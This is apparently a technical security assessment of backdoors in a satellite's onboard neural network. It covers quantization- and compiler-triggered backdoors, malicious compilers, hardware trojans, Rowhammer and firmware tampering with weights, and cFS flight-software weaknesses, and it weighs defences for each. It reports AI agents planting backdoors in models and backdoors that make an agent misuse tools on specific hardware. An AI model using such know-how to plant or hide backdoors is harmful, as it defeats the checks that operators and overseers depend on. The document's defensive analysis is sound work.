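In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) used TensorFlow Lite, whose file format the aircraft detector uses, to demonstrate the problem. They trained nine models, using three network designs on each of three image collections. At full precision, the models gave the attacker's label to about 1% of triggered images or fewer, which ordinary mistakes would explain. After standard conversion to 8 bits, they gave it to between 98.8% and 100% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than half a percentage point, so an accuracy test after conversion wouldn't have raised suspicion either.

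Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that tuning the tool could not prevent the attack, because the weakness comes from rounding a finished model, whichever program does it.

Evans and Tanner repeated Hong and colleagues' similar 2021 experiment at three levels of precision, training each model five times. The table gives average attack success rates on small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give about 10%.

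| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.8% | 91.8% | 78.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 11.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| ResNet18 | 24.4% | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| VGG16 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 90.3% |

VGG16's backdoor is harder to catch because it appeared only at 4 bits, while the 8-bit version behaved like the original. A team that tested the 8-bit version and later switched to 4 bits to save memory would install a backdoor that its tests could not have found. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, VGG16's backdoor also worked at 8 bits, with an average success rate of 73%. The standard deviation was 48 percentage points, so the backdoor probably hardly worked in some runs.

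Evans and Tanner also trained models whose backdoors appeared after pruning, another conversion step. In the language model RoBERTa, removing the smallest 5% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 1.0% to 99.7%. An assessor should therefore count every step that changes the weights as part of the conversion.

### A limit below which conversion is harmless

Sometimes arithmetic can rule out a changed answer. Let γ be the margin, the lead of the correct label's score over the next best. Let L measure how fast the scores change as the weights change, and let ‖Δθ‖ be the square root of the sum of all the squared weight changes. Evans and Tanner prove that the answer for a given input can change only if

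γ ≤ √2·L·‖Δθ‖

For one image and one ResNet18 network, the measured margin was 2.55 and the estimated L was about 564. By these figures, the network's answer would stay the same as long as the total change was below 2.55/(1.414 × 564), or about 0.0032.

That is a very small allowance for a network with about 11 million weights. Even with a step of only 0.001, rounding typically moves each weight by about 0.0003, which gives a total change of about 1. This is about 300 times the limit, so the formula can't guarantee that the 8-bit version gives the same answer. The formula is also conservative. When Evans and Tanner pruned this network, the answer changed only after the right-hand side had reached about 73.

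The formula may be more useful for tiny networks. In the control network with 193 weights, rounding with a step of 0.01 gives a total change of only about 0.04. An assessor could work out which inputs have a large enough margin to be safe. However, the result is reliable only if the estimate of L is accurate, and each calculation covers one input.

### Treating the weights before conversion

Another approach is to disturb the weights slightly so that the attacker's planned rounding no longer happens. Ma and colleagues recommended adding random noise. Yang and colleagues propose a more directed method, QVec, which converts the model once, records how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weights a little the other way:

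W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

Here W stands for the original weights, Q(W) for the rounded ones, and α for the size of the correction. With α = 0.1 and the earlier step of 0.01, rounding would raise the weight 0.0151 by 0.0049, so QVec first lowers it to 0.01461, and it rounds to 0.01 instead of 0.02. QVec raises the weight 0.0149 enough that it rounds to 0.02 instead of 0.01. A weight of 0.012 becomes 0.0122 and still rounds to 0.01. QVec therefore reverses the rounding only of weights close to the halfway point.

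Yang and colleagues compared this with random noise and two earlier defences: EFRAP, which changes the rounding rule, and LAC, which corrects the network's internal signals. Their results for MobileNetV2, a design intended for small devices, under one of two attacks were:

| Treatment | Accuracy, 8 bits | Attack success, 8 bits | Accuracy, 4 bits | Attack success, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.3% |
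| Random noise | 92.8% | 5.8% | 69.8% | 32.8% |
| EFRAP | 92.3% | 0.5% | 88.8% | 5.4% |
| LAC | 92.3% | 0.5% | 89.0% | 5.4% |
| QVec | 91.1% | 0.2% | 90.9% | 18.2% |

The three purpose-built methods nearly eliminated the backdoor at 8 bits but lowered accuracy by one to three points. None of the methods worked well enough at 4 bits for a part that controls braking.

QVec's figures may also be optimistic, because the published procedure chooses the α with the lowest attack success rate among those that preserve accuracy. Measuring that rate requires the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have. QVec also doesn't cover backdoors that already work at full precision.

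Converting a model for the device doesn't reliably remove backdoors. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports experiments on backdoors that AI agents had planted in image and text models. In one version of the content filter ShieldGemma 2, the backdoor worked on every triggered input after quantization to 8 bits and to 4 bits. Quantization removed the backdoor from the other content filters tested, but it also ruined those models.

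### Why an honest compiler changes the results

A compiler can change a model's outputs without rounding the weights to fewer bits. To save time, it merges operations and reorders sums. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example. The original network calculates

((0.1·x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0

and the compiler shortens this to 0.1·x + 0.2. On paper the two are equal. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, with x = 0, the first gives 0.19999999999999998 and the second gives 0.2, because the two versions round at different points.

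Differences this small rarely matter, but they mean that "the compiled model is the same as the original" can have several meanings. Chen and colleagues define three, where M is the original model and C the compiled one:

- **Semantic equivalence:** M and C give identical scores for every possible input.
- **Decision equivalence:** M and C choose the same label for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
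- **Observable decision equivalence:** M and C choose the same label for every input in a finite test set.

They tried three models on 100 random images each, using three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. No combination was semantically equivalent, but the scores differed by less than a millionth and all the labels agreed, so every combination met the third definition.

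Testing can confirm only the third definition. A single mismatch disproves either of the others, but confirming them would require testing every possible input, and there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels. The docking camera outputs a distance, so it also needs an adapted definition. The assessor might require the two versions of the model to agree within 0.1% on every test image.

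### What agreement on a sample proves

Suppose the two versions disagree on a share p of the images the camera will capture. The chance that they agree on all n independent random images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on p, which is roughly 3/n for large n. Agreement on 100 images therefore puts the bound at about 3%, and agreement on 10,000 puts it at about 0.03%. At 25 frames per second, a disagreement rate of 0.03% would still mean 27 frames an hour on which the versions differ.

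Chen and colleagues' later measurements show why 100 images are too few. Over whole test sets, the original and compiled versions of clean models disagreed on up to 0.06% of images, so they failed decision equivalence even though neither the models nor the compiler had been tampered with. A test with 100 images would miss a disagreement rate of 0.06% about 94% of the time, while a test with 10,000 images would miss it about 0.25% of the time.

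These limits hold only for images drawn the same way as the test images. If the assessor samples laboratory photographs, the result doesn't cover images taken in sunlight in orbit. Random sampling also almost never draws an image containing a trigger, so two versions could agree on all 10,000 test images and still disagree on every image that contains one.

### Exploiting an honest compiler

Chen and colleagues then built models in which the tiny differences introduced by compilation determine whether a backdoor is active. They tested six models with the same three unmodified compilers on two kinds of hardware, for a total of 36 combinations. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than guessing, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the attack success rate ranged from 96.6% to 100%. The paper's abstract reports 100%,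 the rate reached in 20 of the 36 combinations.

On clean images, the original and compiled versions of the backdoored models agreed at least 99.91% of the time, compared with 99.94% for clean models, so the agreement rate would not have revealed the backdoor.

One version of the attack succeeded on 99.79% of triggered images with PyTorch's compiler on the graphics chip, but did no better than guessing in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. An assessor who tested that model on an office computer's processor would have missed the attack. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) examines a related attack that exploits numerical differences between processors. The test board should therefore have the same chip as the product.

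Further training on clean data helped only partly. In three models, it cut the attack success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models. Formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, doesn't yet solve the problem. Existing methods for these compilers check for logical mistakes, but a logically correct compiler can still round numbers differently.

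Chen and colleagues also tested models that nobody had tampered with. They compiled 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them. To find the triggers, they started with images on which a model's top two labels were almost tied, kept those whose label changed after compilation, and removed as many pixels as they could while the change still happened at least 80% of the time.

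This is weaker than a planted backdoor because the remaining patterns were large and the method breaks near-ties instead of forcing a label that an attacker chose in advance. The method is still useful to defenders, since searching for near-ties finds disagreements much faster than sampling random images.

### When the tool itself is dishonest

In the attacks described so far, the model is crafted to exploit untampered tools. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, studied the opposite case, in which a malicious compiler adds a backdoor to a sound model. They used a modified copy of TVM and achieved a 100% attack success rate with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Their image trigger depended on 300 yes-or-no conditions, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, too many for a tester to search even with knowledge of the general scheme. The text trigger had only about 22 such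 conditions, but it still didn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

Yang and colleagues mention two 2026 attacks, QURA and LLMQuA, that tamper with quantization tools in the same spirit. The two cases call for different remedies:

| | Honest tool, crafted model | Dishonest tool, sound model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changed | The model's weights | The converter or compiler |
| Backdoor in the original model | Dormant | Absent |
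| Result of repeating the conversion with the same tool | The same backdoored file | The same backdoored file |
| Result of using a clean copy of the tool | The backdoor still appears | The backdoor is gone |
| Result of replacing the model | The backdoor is gone | The new model gets one too |

An exact rebuild, which is such good evidence of a file's origin, can therefore succeed in both cases without exposing anything.

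Clifford and colleagues also looked for their backdoor in a compiled program. The malicious compiler had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, in a program with tens of thousands. They judged that an analyst who didn't already know the attack would generally not find the backdoor. Language models have since made compiled code much easier to read, but they still miss backdoors.

Other defences have gaps too. A signature on the compiler shows who issued it, and ordinary compiler tests look for accidental bugs. Running the model a second time on a slightly noisy copy of the image would disrupt this trigger, but it doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

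Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. The advice is sound but hard to follow. Google has supplied the compiler for its Coral chip without source code, so the aircraft detector would break this rule. Such a project has to either choose another chip or accept the risk and confine the model.

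### Why detectors struggle with converted files

Backdoor detectors are usually designed for full-precision models. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted an ordinary backdoor, active at every precision, in two image classifiers and ran five detectors on each. At full precision, Neural Cleanse found both backdoors and the other four detectors found neither. None of the five found a backdoor in the 8-bit versions, although the backdoors still worked on over 99% of triggered images.

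In one full-precision model, Neural Cleanse found a trigger of size 215.6 for the attacker's class, well below the median of 282.1. In the 8-bit version, every class's trigger had a size of 27.9.

Identical results for every class suggest that the search had stalled. The PyTorch function that Pandey and Ye used converts fully connected layers but not convolutional ones, so it probably changed only the last layer of each network. Once converted, that layer doesn't supply the gradients the search needs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a problem with the testing tool than of quantization hiding the backdoor.

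An emulator can get round this by loading the rounded weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the model calculates almost as it would on the device and a training library can still estimate gradients. Ma and colleagues built one because their computer took about six seconds per image to run TensorFlow Lite's integer arithmetic. Neural Cleanse flagged only four of their nine converted models, even though the team had deliberately chosen a trigger that is easy to detect.

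### From the verified model to the released file

The following procedure covers both crafted models and dishonest tools. Each step has a cost and leaves something unchecked.

1. **Convert the model in-house.** Start from the original file whose origin the assessor has already checked. The team needs the supplier's calibration data and somebody who knows the converter well. This step removes the supplier's conversion computer from the list of things to trust, but an honest conversion can still activate a dormant backdoor.

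2. **Fix and record the tools.** The record should include the version and hash of every tool, all settings, the calibration file and the target chip. The team should build the tools from reviewed source code where it can. Old versions miss security fixes, so the conversion computer should stay off the network. If the chosen version is malicious, fixing it in place only makes the result repeatable.

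3. **Compare the weights and the outputs.** If the converter always rounds to the nearest value, each weight has one correct integer, and a short independent program can check all of them in seconds. It must first allow for layers that the converter has merged. Converters that may round either way, as EFRAP does, leave room for tampering and rule out this simple check. The team should then compare the original model, the final file and a build from a second tool on at least 10,000 realistic images, and search for near-ties. A second tool takes time to set up, and some chips have only one compiler. Clifford and colleagues warn that extra compilers give attackers more ways in, so the second build should serve only for comparison and never go into the product. Even this comparison is unlikely to reveal a well-chosen trigger.

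4. **Test the final file for backdoors.** Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantization and also testing the exact configuration that will run. For the second part, the team can search for triggers in an emulator and try every candidate on the real file and chip. Ma and colleagues point out that the work grows with the number of versions, so a product with an 8-bit and a 4-bit version needs two sets of tests. A pass is still weak evidence, since detectors miss many backdoors in converted models.

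5. **Release that exact file.** The hash in the test report should match the hash of the file on the device. Any later change, even to one compiler setting, produces a new file and sends the team back to the third step. This makes small improvements expensive, which is a good reason to settle the number format early.

The last step fails if the device finishes the conversion itself. Some software optimises or compiles a model when it first loads, so the program that runs was never tested. The team should turn this off, or compile the model on an identical board and install the result. Only the supplier can do either for the sealed docking camera, so the contract has to require one of them and give the buyer a way to read back the installed file's hash. A matching hash confirms which file is in the camera, but not that the chip runs it correctly.

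## Deciding how far to trust the chip

The docking camera can hold the exact file that the assessor tested and still give wrong answers. Someone may have altered the chip before the supplier bought it, or may change the weights in memory while the camera runs.

### How an accelerator is made

Most companies that design chips license ready-made designs for standard parts, called IP (intellectual property) cores, and connect them with circuits of their own. The accelerator is often a licensed core. Engineers write the design in a language such as Verilog, which describes what each circuit does. Synthesis software translates the design into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Layout software then places the gates and draws the wires, and a foundry, usually a separate company, makes the chip from this layout.

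| Stage | What it produces | Who could alter the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Design files for the core | The core's vendor; anyone who intercepts the files |
| Integration | The complete design | The chip company's staff |
| Synthesis and layout | Netlist and drawings | The design house; makers of the design software |
| Manufacture | Chips | The foundry |
| Distribution | Parts for sale | Counterfeiters and dishonest dealers |

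*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) points out that one dishonest party is often enough to compromise a chip. The last row matters too, since *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes counterfeit chips entering global distribution channels.

With a reconfigurable chip (FPGA), the foundry makes a blank device and the camera's supplier loads a file that defines the circuit. The foundry then has no accelerator to alter, but anyone who can replace that file can change the circuit, even years after delivery.

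### Why a correct file can give wrong answers

An embedded accelerator usually has too little memory for a whole model. The main processor sends it the weights a portion at a time, and the accelerator holds each portion in a small internal buffer while it calculates. Software can hash the stored file and the copy in main memory, but it normally can't read the buffer. If a circuit changes a weight on its way to the buffer, both hashes still match. A circuit could also change the model's final scores without changing the weights.

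### Hardware trojans in accelerators

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit that somebody adds to a chip during design or manufacture. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor this way often has to add the trojan before anyone has trained the model the chip will run. Warnecke and colleagues avoided this problem with a trojan that does nothing until somebody programs it in the finished product.

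Researchers added a hardware trojan to a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran a traffic-sign classifier on a real FPGA board. Once programmed, the trojan replaced 30 of the classifier's weights during inference. A patch covering 6.25% of the image then made the classifier read stop signs as right-of-way signs 78.15% of the time. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the untampered 8-bit model. The altered accelerator needed 0.24% more circuitry and no extra clock cycles.

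The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That appears to be their share of the last layer, which has about 44,000 parameters. The network, VGG-16, has more than 14 million weights in its convolutional layers alone, so their share of the whole model is far smaller.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack split between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts up to three units in a network so that they respond unusually strongly to the trigger. The model by itself still gives the right answer, but a trojan on the altered chip detects the strong response and changes the final scores.

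With the trojan, the models gave the attacker's label to 100% of triggered images in the one-unit versions and 93–100% in the three-unit version, compared with at most 0.6% without it. Accuracy on clean images fell by up to 2.8 percentage points. Neural Cleanse found nothing in any of the models because no patch changes their answers until they run on the altered chip.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that has no trigger. Accelerators spend most of their time multiplying and adding. Because A + B equals B + A, swapping two wires into an adder leaves every result correct, but it changes which transistors wear out first. One common type of transistor ages while its input is 0. If one wire carries a 0 for 90% of the time and another for 50%, then over four years a transistor on the first is under stress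 for 3.6 years and one on the second for 2 years. An attacker who chooses the swaps well can concentrate the wear where the circuit has the least time to spare, until some sums arrive too late and the chip uses wrong values.

In their simulations, accuracy after four years fell by an average of 51% for convolutional networks, 26% for graph networks and 14% for transformers. The worst loss was 64%. Four years is well within the life of many satellites. However, the attacker can't choose when the failure happens. Running the chip below its rated speed should also delay the errors by giving slow adders more time.

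The strength of the evidence differs a good deal:

| | Warnecke and colleagues | Amgain and colleagues | Heidary and Joardar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Access to the design or manufacture, then to the finished device and its model | The model's weights, a few sample inputs, and control of the design house or foundry | Control of a licensed core or the foundry; no knowledge of the model |
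| What they built | A working accelerator on an FPGA board | Circuit designs, but no chip | No chip |
| What they simulated or estimated | Nothing for the main result; they argue that it carries over to fixed chips | Circuit size and power, for a 45-nanometre process | Wear and the resulting errors |
| Why they expect inspection to fail | The change is small and no clean chip exists for comparison | The change is lost in normal variation between chips | A new chip gives correct results and has almost no extra circuitry |

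The last row contains arguments rather than test results. Amgain and colleagues call their trojan undetectable but say they ran no hardware tests, because they considered them impractical. Their estimates also vary more than the abstract suggests, with added power ranging from 0.01–0.02% in some designs to 3.4% in one accelerator for VGG-16. They limit their claims to specialised accelerators and FPGAs, excluding general-purpose processors and graphics chips.

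### Changing the weights in memory

An attacker can tamper with memory without access to the chip's design. Ordinary memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, and reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows. The Rowhammer attack uses this to flip bits that the attacker's program has no permission to change.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. One flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to as low as 0.1%, and SecurityBrief Asia lists five well-known networks that proved vulnerable.

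A single flipped bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. In the 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. In an 8-bit integer, the worst flip changes the value by only 128 steps, so with a step of 0.01 the same weight would become −0.78. This helps explain why attackers needed several flips to damage a quantized network in earlier work that Warnecke and colleagues cite. Peled and colleagues warn that quantized models may be more sensitive to radiation. This can still be right, because radiation flips bits at random and an 8-bit weight has fewer unimportant bits.

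NVIDIA advised users to turn on error-correcting memory, which stores extra data to detect and repair flipped bits. Tom's Hardware reports that this slows machine-learning tasks by about 10% and reduces usable memory by 6–6.5%. In August 2026, an attack called GPUThor defeated this protection on the same model of card and took full control of the host computer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). NVIDIA had by then recommended error correction for a year (Amir, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, 2026).

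These results concern workstation cards. The principle also applies to embedded boards with ordinary memory, and researchers flipped bits on Android phones in 2016, but success rates may differ. The attacker also has to run a program on the device, which is difficult on a sealed camera that runs only its supplier's software and much easier on a satellite that runs models for paying customers.

Firmware offers a more reliable route. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, demonstrated that compromised infrastructure could change a running model without ordinary security tools detecting the change (Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026)). The company's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes an "integrity gap" between the file that passed its checks and the weights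 that produce answers.

In one demonstration, altered weights raised a chatbot's estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the chatbot told a person with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack takes less than a minute, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks the attack. Both sides can be right, because memory protection helps if it is turned on and the attacker hasn't taken over the component that enforces it.

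Most of the ways an attacker can get in are specific to servers. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Servers also have management controllers, small separate computers that can update firmware even when the main system is off (InfoQ, 2026). A docking camera has no such controller, but it has start-up firmware and drivers, and often other chips that can write directly to memory, so an attacker could still change the model after it is checked and before it runs.

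A team can narrow this gap by hashing the weights in memory repeatedly, instead of only once at start-up. Hashing the 5.22 MB aircraft detector at 100 megabytes per second would take about 0.05 seconds, so doing it every minute would use less than 0.1% of the processor's time. These checks would catch a lasting change but miss one that an attacker reverses between checks, and malicious firmware could falsify the result. The team should also configure the memory hardware so that only the loading program can write to the weights.

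### Inspecting the chip

Each inspection method covers only part of the supply chain. Comparing the chip with its design does not reveal a trojan that was already in the licensed core, and examining the design does not reveal anything the foundry added later.

An assessor can compare a suspect chip with a trusted one by giving both the same inputs and checking for differences in behaviour, power use and timing. This works well for detecting counterfeits and chips from a foundry that altered only some batches. If the core's vendor planted a trojan, every copy contains it, so there is no clean chip to compare against.

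A laboratory can check a chip by removing its layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and reconstructing the circuit. This destroys the sample, so the buyer has to assume that the remaining chips are the same. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice, partly because an inspector who recovers the circuit still has to recognise a trojan in an unfamiliar design.

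Buyers who have a chip's original drawings have a better chance of detecting tampering, because they only have to look for differences between the drawings and the chip. In 2023 a German team, one of whom also worked on *Evil from Within*, tested this on four chips. One group made 40 small changes to the drawings, and another compared the altered drawings with microscope images of the chips. The second group found 37 of the changes and missed three, all on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres. Newer accelerators often have even smaller features, and buyers of commercial chips rarely get the drawings.

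**Power and timing.** Warnecke and colleagues' trojan added no clock cycles, so timing alone would not reveal it. Whether power measurements help depends on the size of the trojan and the number of chips. Suppose power use normally varies between chips with a standard deviation of 2%. With n clean and n suspect chips, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

2% × √(2/n)

With ten chips of each kind, the standard error is about 0.9%, so an increase of 3.4% would be nearly four standard errors. An increase of 0.02% would need about 180,000 chips of each kind to reach three standard errors. Amgain and colleagues are therefore right about their smallest trojans, but a buyer with a clean batch could probably have found the largest.

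Formal verification software can prove that a chip's design has a stated property, for example that every weight reaches the multiplier exactly as it left memory. A proof of that property would rule out Warnecke and colleagues' trojan in that design. But to run the proof, the buyer needs the source design, which vendors of closed cores seldom share. If the vendor runs it, the buyer has to trust the party under suspicion. A proof about the design also doesn't cover the finished chip. Software that checks whether two circuits are logically equivalent would pass the rewired adders, because their sums are identical.

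Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used language models to list what needs protecting, propose attacks and write tests for a module that receives configuration commands in NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator design. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The test bench flagged 30 of them as violations because they reached other parts of the accelerator. The other request went to an unused address.

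The experiment found that an access check was missing from public source code, where anyone can see the omission, and a complete chip may perform the check elsewhere. The result therefore isn't a detection rate for trojans. Hasan and colleagues stress that simulation or formal proof must back up the language model's output. The work does show how a small team could now examine an open design it previously had no time to read. As with firmware, the team could measure detection by planting a harmless trojan in a copy of the design.

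**Trusted foundries.** Governments can vet a factory and its staff, and the United States and the European Union subsidise domestic chipmaking partly to gain control over supply. Vetting a foundry reduces only the risk of tampering during manufacture. Warnecke and colleagues point out that design files, employees, design tools and every licensed core need the same care. They also discuss publishing the whole design so that outsiders can check it, though a dishonest foundry could still alter the design.

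The buyer of a sealed docking camera cannot perform most of these checks. The buyer has no drawings or source design, and six modules are too few for useful power statistics.

### Running the same model on another maker's chip

The buyer can compare the camera's chip with one from another manufacturer without knowing how either works inside. For this, the contract has to give the buyer the model file and a way to feed stored images into the camera.

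An 8-bit model allows a stricter comparison. The order of additions affects floating-point sums but not integer sums, so two correct chips should get the same totals in each layer. Their results may differ by one step after they scale a total back to 8 bits, because manufacturers round differently. The assessor can accept a one-step difference and investigate anything larger.

Suppose the true distance is 20 metres and a trigger makes an altered chip report 22.2 metres. None of the three studies attacked a distance network, so the example assumes that their methods would work on one. The assessor would see the following:

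| Cause | Ordinary images, before launch | Triggered images, in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan that replaces weights, already programmed | Possibly small differences | 22.2 m on one chip, 20 m on the other |
| The same trojan, programmed after the test | Agreement | 22.2 m on one chip, 20 m on the other |
| Attack split between model and chip | Agreement | 22.2 m on one chip, 20 m on the other |
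| Circuits that wear out early | Agreement | Growing errors, with or without a trigger |
| Backdoor in the model itself | Agreement | 22.2 m on both chips |
| Same altered core in both chips | Usually agreement | 22.2 m on both chips |

In the first row, the replaced weights stay in place for every image, so they can change the network's internal values even when no trigger is present. Comparing only the final distances might miss these changes. Comparing every layer would be more sensitive, although a replaced weight has no effect on an image that gives it an input of zero.

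Most of the trojans in the table pass the test before launch, however many ordinary images the assessor uses. A second chip is much more useful in flight, when it processes the same triggered image as the first, but running it takes power. Church and Nikolian's largest network took 419.8 milliseconds per image on a board drawing 10.8 watts, so checking one frame per second would average about 4.5 watts, plus whatever the board draws while idle. Checking one frame in 25 could be enough for a trigger fixed to the target spacecraft, which would stay in view for many frames, but it might miss a brief flash.

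When two chips disagree, the controller should stop the approach unless a third chip or another sensor can show which one is right.

A satellite that lacks the power to run a second chip can carry test images and their correct outputs, calculated on the ground. Running the images through the chip before each approach and comparing the results with the correct outputs would reveal early wear, radiation damage and many changes to the weights, but not a trojan that activates only on a trigger.

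The two chips need different accelerator cores and, ideally, different foundries. Buying from two brands doesn't guarantee either, because both brands can license the same core or have their designs made at the same foundry. The bill of materials should name each chip's core and foundry, and the buyer should ask if it doesn't.

A disagreement can also come from the model. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the security company CertiK demonstrated how floating-point differences could make an AI agent use its tools harmfully only on particular hardware. To tell whether the chip or the model is at fault, the assessor can reproduce the suspect chip's documented arithmetic in software on an ordinary computer. If the software also gives 22.2 metres, the chip is following its specification and the fault is probably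 in the model. If it gives 20 metres, the chip is doing something its documentation doesn't describe.

### How likely are such attacks?

The public record gives little reason to expect attacks of this kind on AI accelerators. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread ones. They do cite a hidden access function in a military-grade FPGA, but engineers have disputed whether somebody planted it or left it there after testing.

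The effort and risk involved are another reason to doubt that someone would plant a trojan in the chip. The attacker described by Warnecke and colleagues has to get into the chip's supply chain and later gain access to the finished device. Anyone who can reprogram a deployed camera could often change its model or firmware directly, which is easier and needs no trojan. A company caught selling altered chips could also lose its business.

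But a trojan costs much less for an attacker already inside the supply chain. A core's vendor can add one before the foundry makes the expensive masks that print the circuit, which adds almost nothing to the manufacturing bill. The trojan then goes into every product that uses the core, and the attacker can choose to program it in only some of them. Warnecke and colleagues argue that states and multinational corporations could afford this, and they name military and aerospace systems as likely targets. A trojan also survives the model and firmware checks that would expose a cheaper attack, so it becomes more attractive as other defences improve.

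In 2024 Israel used pagers with hidden explosives, sold through front companies, against Hezbollah. The operation shows that states are willing to fund years of work to sabotage hardware through its supply chain, though it did not involve altered circuits.

The evidence that states can tamper with chips is convincing, but the evidence that they do so often is weak. A commercial satellite operator running a cloud filter can reasonably buy its accelerator from an authorised distributor, turn on memory protection and take no further precautions. For the docking camera, the stored test images add little overhead and also catch ordinary faults, so they are worth including even if an attack is unlikely. A second chip from another maker is worth the extra power if the satellite will approach military or otherwise valuable spacecraft, because a state might then have a reason to cause a collision.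 Mass-market chips from general stock are harder to target because an attacker can't easily tell which of them will end up in a particular satellite.

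## Limiting what a supplied component can do on board

The docking camera could pass every check on its records, model and chip and still contain something harmful that somebody hid in it. The damage it could then do depends on the design of the rest of the satellite.

The supplier provides the camera as a module and a driver. The module has its own processor, which runs the distance network and sends each result along a cable. The driver is a program on the satellite's main computer that reads the cable and passes the distance to the controller. A tampered module can send false distances, but a tampered driver can do much more because it runs beside the programs that operate the thrusters, batteries and radio.

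### What a cFS application can reach

More than 40 NASA missions have adopted the agency's open-source flight software, the Core Flight System (cFS), according to *Trust Without Boundaries* (Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues, 2026). Small teams also use it. *Development of an Open-Source Spacecraft Bus for the PULSE-A CubeSat* (2025) describes a small satellite that runs cFS on Debian Linux.

A cFS mission consists of applications, roughly one for each device or job, and a few core services that start the applications, keep time, log events and carry messages. An application publishes each message under a numeric message ID, and the message service, called the software bus, delivers it to every application subscribed to that ID. For example, the camera's driver would publish distances under one ID. The controller would subscribe to that ID, and so might the application that sends data to the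 ground.

The bus checks a message's format but not its sender. The camera's driver can therefore read any traffic it subscribes to, including data that has nothing to do with docking. It can also send commands to other devices and publish under another device's message ID, and the receivers will treat the message as that device's own. cFS gives every application an identity number, but ordinary messages don't carry it.

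The applications also share one area of memory, so a faulty or malicious one can overwrite another's data without using the bus. Any application can call core functions that restart other applications or change the spacecraft's clock. At startup, cFS loads every program on a list without checking signatures.

To test whether these weaknesses matter in practice, Vanlyssel and colleagues wrote a cFS application with no special permissions. They ran it in NOS3, a NASA simulator in which real flight software operates simulated devices. The application stopped and restarted an unrelated application, sent messages under a false identity, and commanded a device that wasn't its own. Nothing in the logs or on the ground reliably distinguished its commands from legitimate ones. After a processor reset, the application recovered its stored data and resumed running.

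All 18 components in the simulator's standard set-up were exposed to at least one of these five abuses. They included OnAIR, NASA's platform for running AI on board, and the component that encrypts the radio link. Where an abuse didn't apply, it was because the component had no suitable device or interface, not because cFS blocked it. Real missions may configure cFS more strictly than the simulator does.

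Switching to a different framework wouldn't solve the problem. F Prime, which flew on NASA's Mars helicopter, also usually runs its components in shared memory. KubOS and the European NanoSat MO Framework run each application as a separate process, which is better, but neither has a documented way for a service to verify which application sent a request. The team relied mostly on documentation for these frameworks, so individual missions may have added protections the team didn't see.

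### Three sets of experiments

In *SpyChain*, Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker inside a supplier could do with this freedom. They added malicious components to NOS3 that behaved normally at first and later copied the satellite's telemetry to an unauthorised ground station. The five scenarios differed in the number of malicious components, what triggered the copying, and how the components coordinated.

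| Scenario | Malicious components | Start of the copying | Coordination | Who might notice, in the team's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | After a set time | None needed | Analysts, before launch |
| 2 | One | When sensor data indicated orbit | None needed | Analysts, before launch |
| 3 | Two | After a set time | Software bus | Operators, from the bus traffic |
| 4 | Two | When sensor data indicated orbit | Software bus | Operators, from the bus traffic |
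| 5 | Two | When sensor data indicated orbit | Outside the bus, through the operating system | Nobody |

The team judged that only the fifth scenario was hidden both before launch and from operators. This judgment rests more on argument than on measurement, because the team didn't run the analysis tools it expected to catch the single components. According to the paper, the bus messages in scenarios 3 and 4 look routine on the operators' screens, so those two scenarios may be harder to notice than the table suggests.

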